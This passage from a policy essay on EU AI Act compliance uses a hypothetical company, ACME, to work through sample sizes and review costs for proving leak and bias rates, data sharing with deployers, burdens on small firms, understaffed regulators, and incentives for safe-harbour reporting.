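Suppose ACME wants to show compliance separately for customers in ten languages. Without a judge, it needs 87,000 outputs and 2,900 hours of review, about a month's work for 18 people. The assistant produces only 40,000 outputs a month, so ACME would have to collect data for longer, particularly for the rarer languages. If the true rate is 0.3% in every language and each test has a 90% chance of passing, ACME has only about a 35% chance of passing all ten.

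A judge that already reads every output costs no more for ten groups than for one. But it may miss more leaks in French than in English, so people have to check each language for leaks it missed.

#### Ways to reduce the bill

Sampling by risk is probably the most useful way to save time. Suppose the tenth of tickets with long quotations lead to leaks 2.1% of the time and the rest 0.1% of the time, which gives the same overall rate of 0.3%. If a third of the sample comes from the risky tenth and ACME weights the results accordingly, people need to read about 5,300 outputs instead of 8,700, which saves more than 110 hours without a judge. If ACME is wrong about which tickets are risky, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

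Shared tools could help too. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. An industry association could test scanners once, on phone numbers from many countries, and publish the results for all its members. Each company would still have to check a sample of its own outputs, because its customers may write differently. And if every company adopted the scanner that tested best, they would all miss the same leaks.

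### Providers need data that deployers hold

The recruitment tool has a different problem, because a single employer may not have enough data. Suppose 50 employers use the tool, and each receives applications from 30 qualified women a year. Establishing whether the gap is below 3 points takes about 730 qualified women and as many men, so none of the employers could do it alone. Together they would have enough women in about six months.

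ACME can combine the figures only if the employers supply them. Somebody at each company has to judge which applicants were qualified, preferably without seeing the tool's ranking. The employer pays for this work but gets little benefit from its own few cases. The Act doesn't guarantee that ACME will get these figures, so ACME's contract should require employers to supply totals for each group, perhaps in return for a discount.

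Deployers may also misunderstand their own role. An adviser writing for IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, repeatedly found deployers of high-risk systems who thought evidence was "the vendor's job". This is one adviser's experience, but the mistake is easy to make because the Act's longest list of duties applies to providers. An employer can't use ACME's test results to prove that its recruiters supervise the tool.

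### What small firms can reasonably show

The required sample size depends on the leak rate and the limit, not on company size. A start-up with 1,000 outputs a month would need almost nine months to collect 8,700, and the 290 hours of reading could take up a large share of its staff's time. A large competitor can spread the cost of the same work over millions of customers.

The Act's proportionate monitoring duty and simplified quality management rules give small firms some relief, but they don't reduce the number of outputs someone has to read to prove the same limit.

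A small firm could instead make a weaker claim and support it properly. If its true leak rate is 0.3%, reading 1,000 outputs takes 33 hours and gives it about a four-in-five chance of showing that the rate is below 1%. Customers could then decide whether "below 1%" is good enough. That seems better than letting small firms report "below 0.5%" on evidence that doesn't support it. For medical or benefits decisions, though, the weaker claim may not be acceptable, and a firm that can't afford to support the stronger one perhaps shouldn't be selling the system.

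### Can authorities read continuous evidence?

Many authorities are barely set up. Member states had to name theirs by August 2025. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, Marcelin (2026) counted only 8 of 27 countries on the Commission's list of contact points by March 2026. In August, Denmark still hadn't designated its national supervisor, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The Act requires national authorities to have adequate money, staff and technical resources, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, but experts are still hard to hire.

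The Commission's own teams are small too. The unit that evaluates advanced models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a September New York Times report that put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people. The July amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), calls for adequate resources but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. It also gives the AI Office up to four months to tell a national authority whether it will act on a request about a system the Office supervises, and a weekly check would produce about 17 more results in that time.

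An authority that received weekly results for 1,000 systems, with ten metrics each, would get 520,000 results a year. If 5% were false alarms and each took an hour to examine, the false alarms alone would occupy about 16 full-time staff. FedRAMP's reviewers couldn't keep up with 26 submissions in its first pilot.

Authorities could more realistically receive only confirmed failures and inspect a random selection of the remaining systems. Without those inspections, a provider that never confirmed a failure would never attract attention. The rules on the European Commission's *Article 74* page already give authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and development data where they need it, through a software interface if appropriate. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. These rules don't require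 authorities to watch a constant stream of results, and most authorities probably shouldn't try.

### The fear of finding something

A company may prefer not to measure a problem that it would then have to report. Under Article 20, ACME's duty to act begins when it has reason to think the tool doesn't comply, and each additional metric could give it that reason. A rejected applicant's lawyer might also ask for the failed checks. Rao and colleagues' participants mentioned the lack of incentives to report incidents, and one of the papers the team reviewed cites legal exposure as an obstacle to openness. Uuk reports that some members of the European Parliament want to add liability provisions to the Act, which could increase the risk.

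Deliberately not looking for problems is a poor defence under the Act, since Article 72 requires providers to collect data actively. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software released after 9 December 2026, a court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company fails to do so. But the directive doesn't cover discrimination on its own, so it would do little to change ACME's incentives for the recruitment tool. A company can also formally comply with Article 72 while choosing metrics that are unlikely to reveal anything embarrassing.

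Protected reporting would address this more directly. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes the names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The AI Act has a weaker version. When authorities set a fine, Article 99 requires them to consider whether the company reported the infringement itself, but the company can't know in advance how much that will help.

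A stronger rule could guarantee that a provider won't be fined for a failed check that it reports within a fixed period and corrects. Applicants who missed out on a job because of the fault should still be able to sue, so some of the fear would remain. A provider that delays should also lose the protection. ACME would deserve it if it reported the 5-point gap in the week it confirmed the gap, but not if its engineers had known since the spring.
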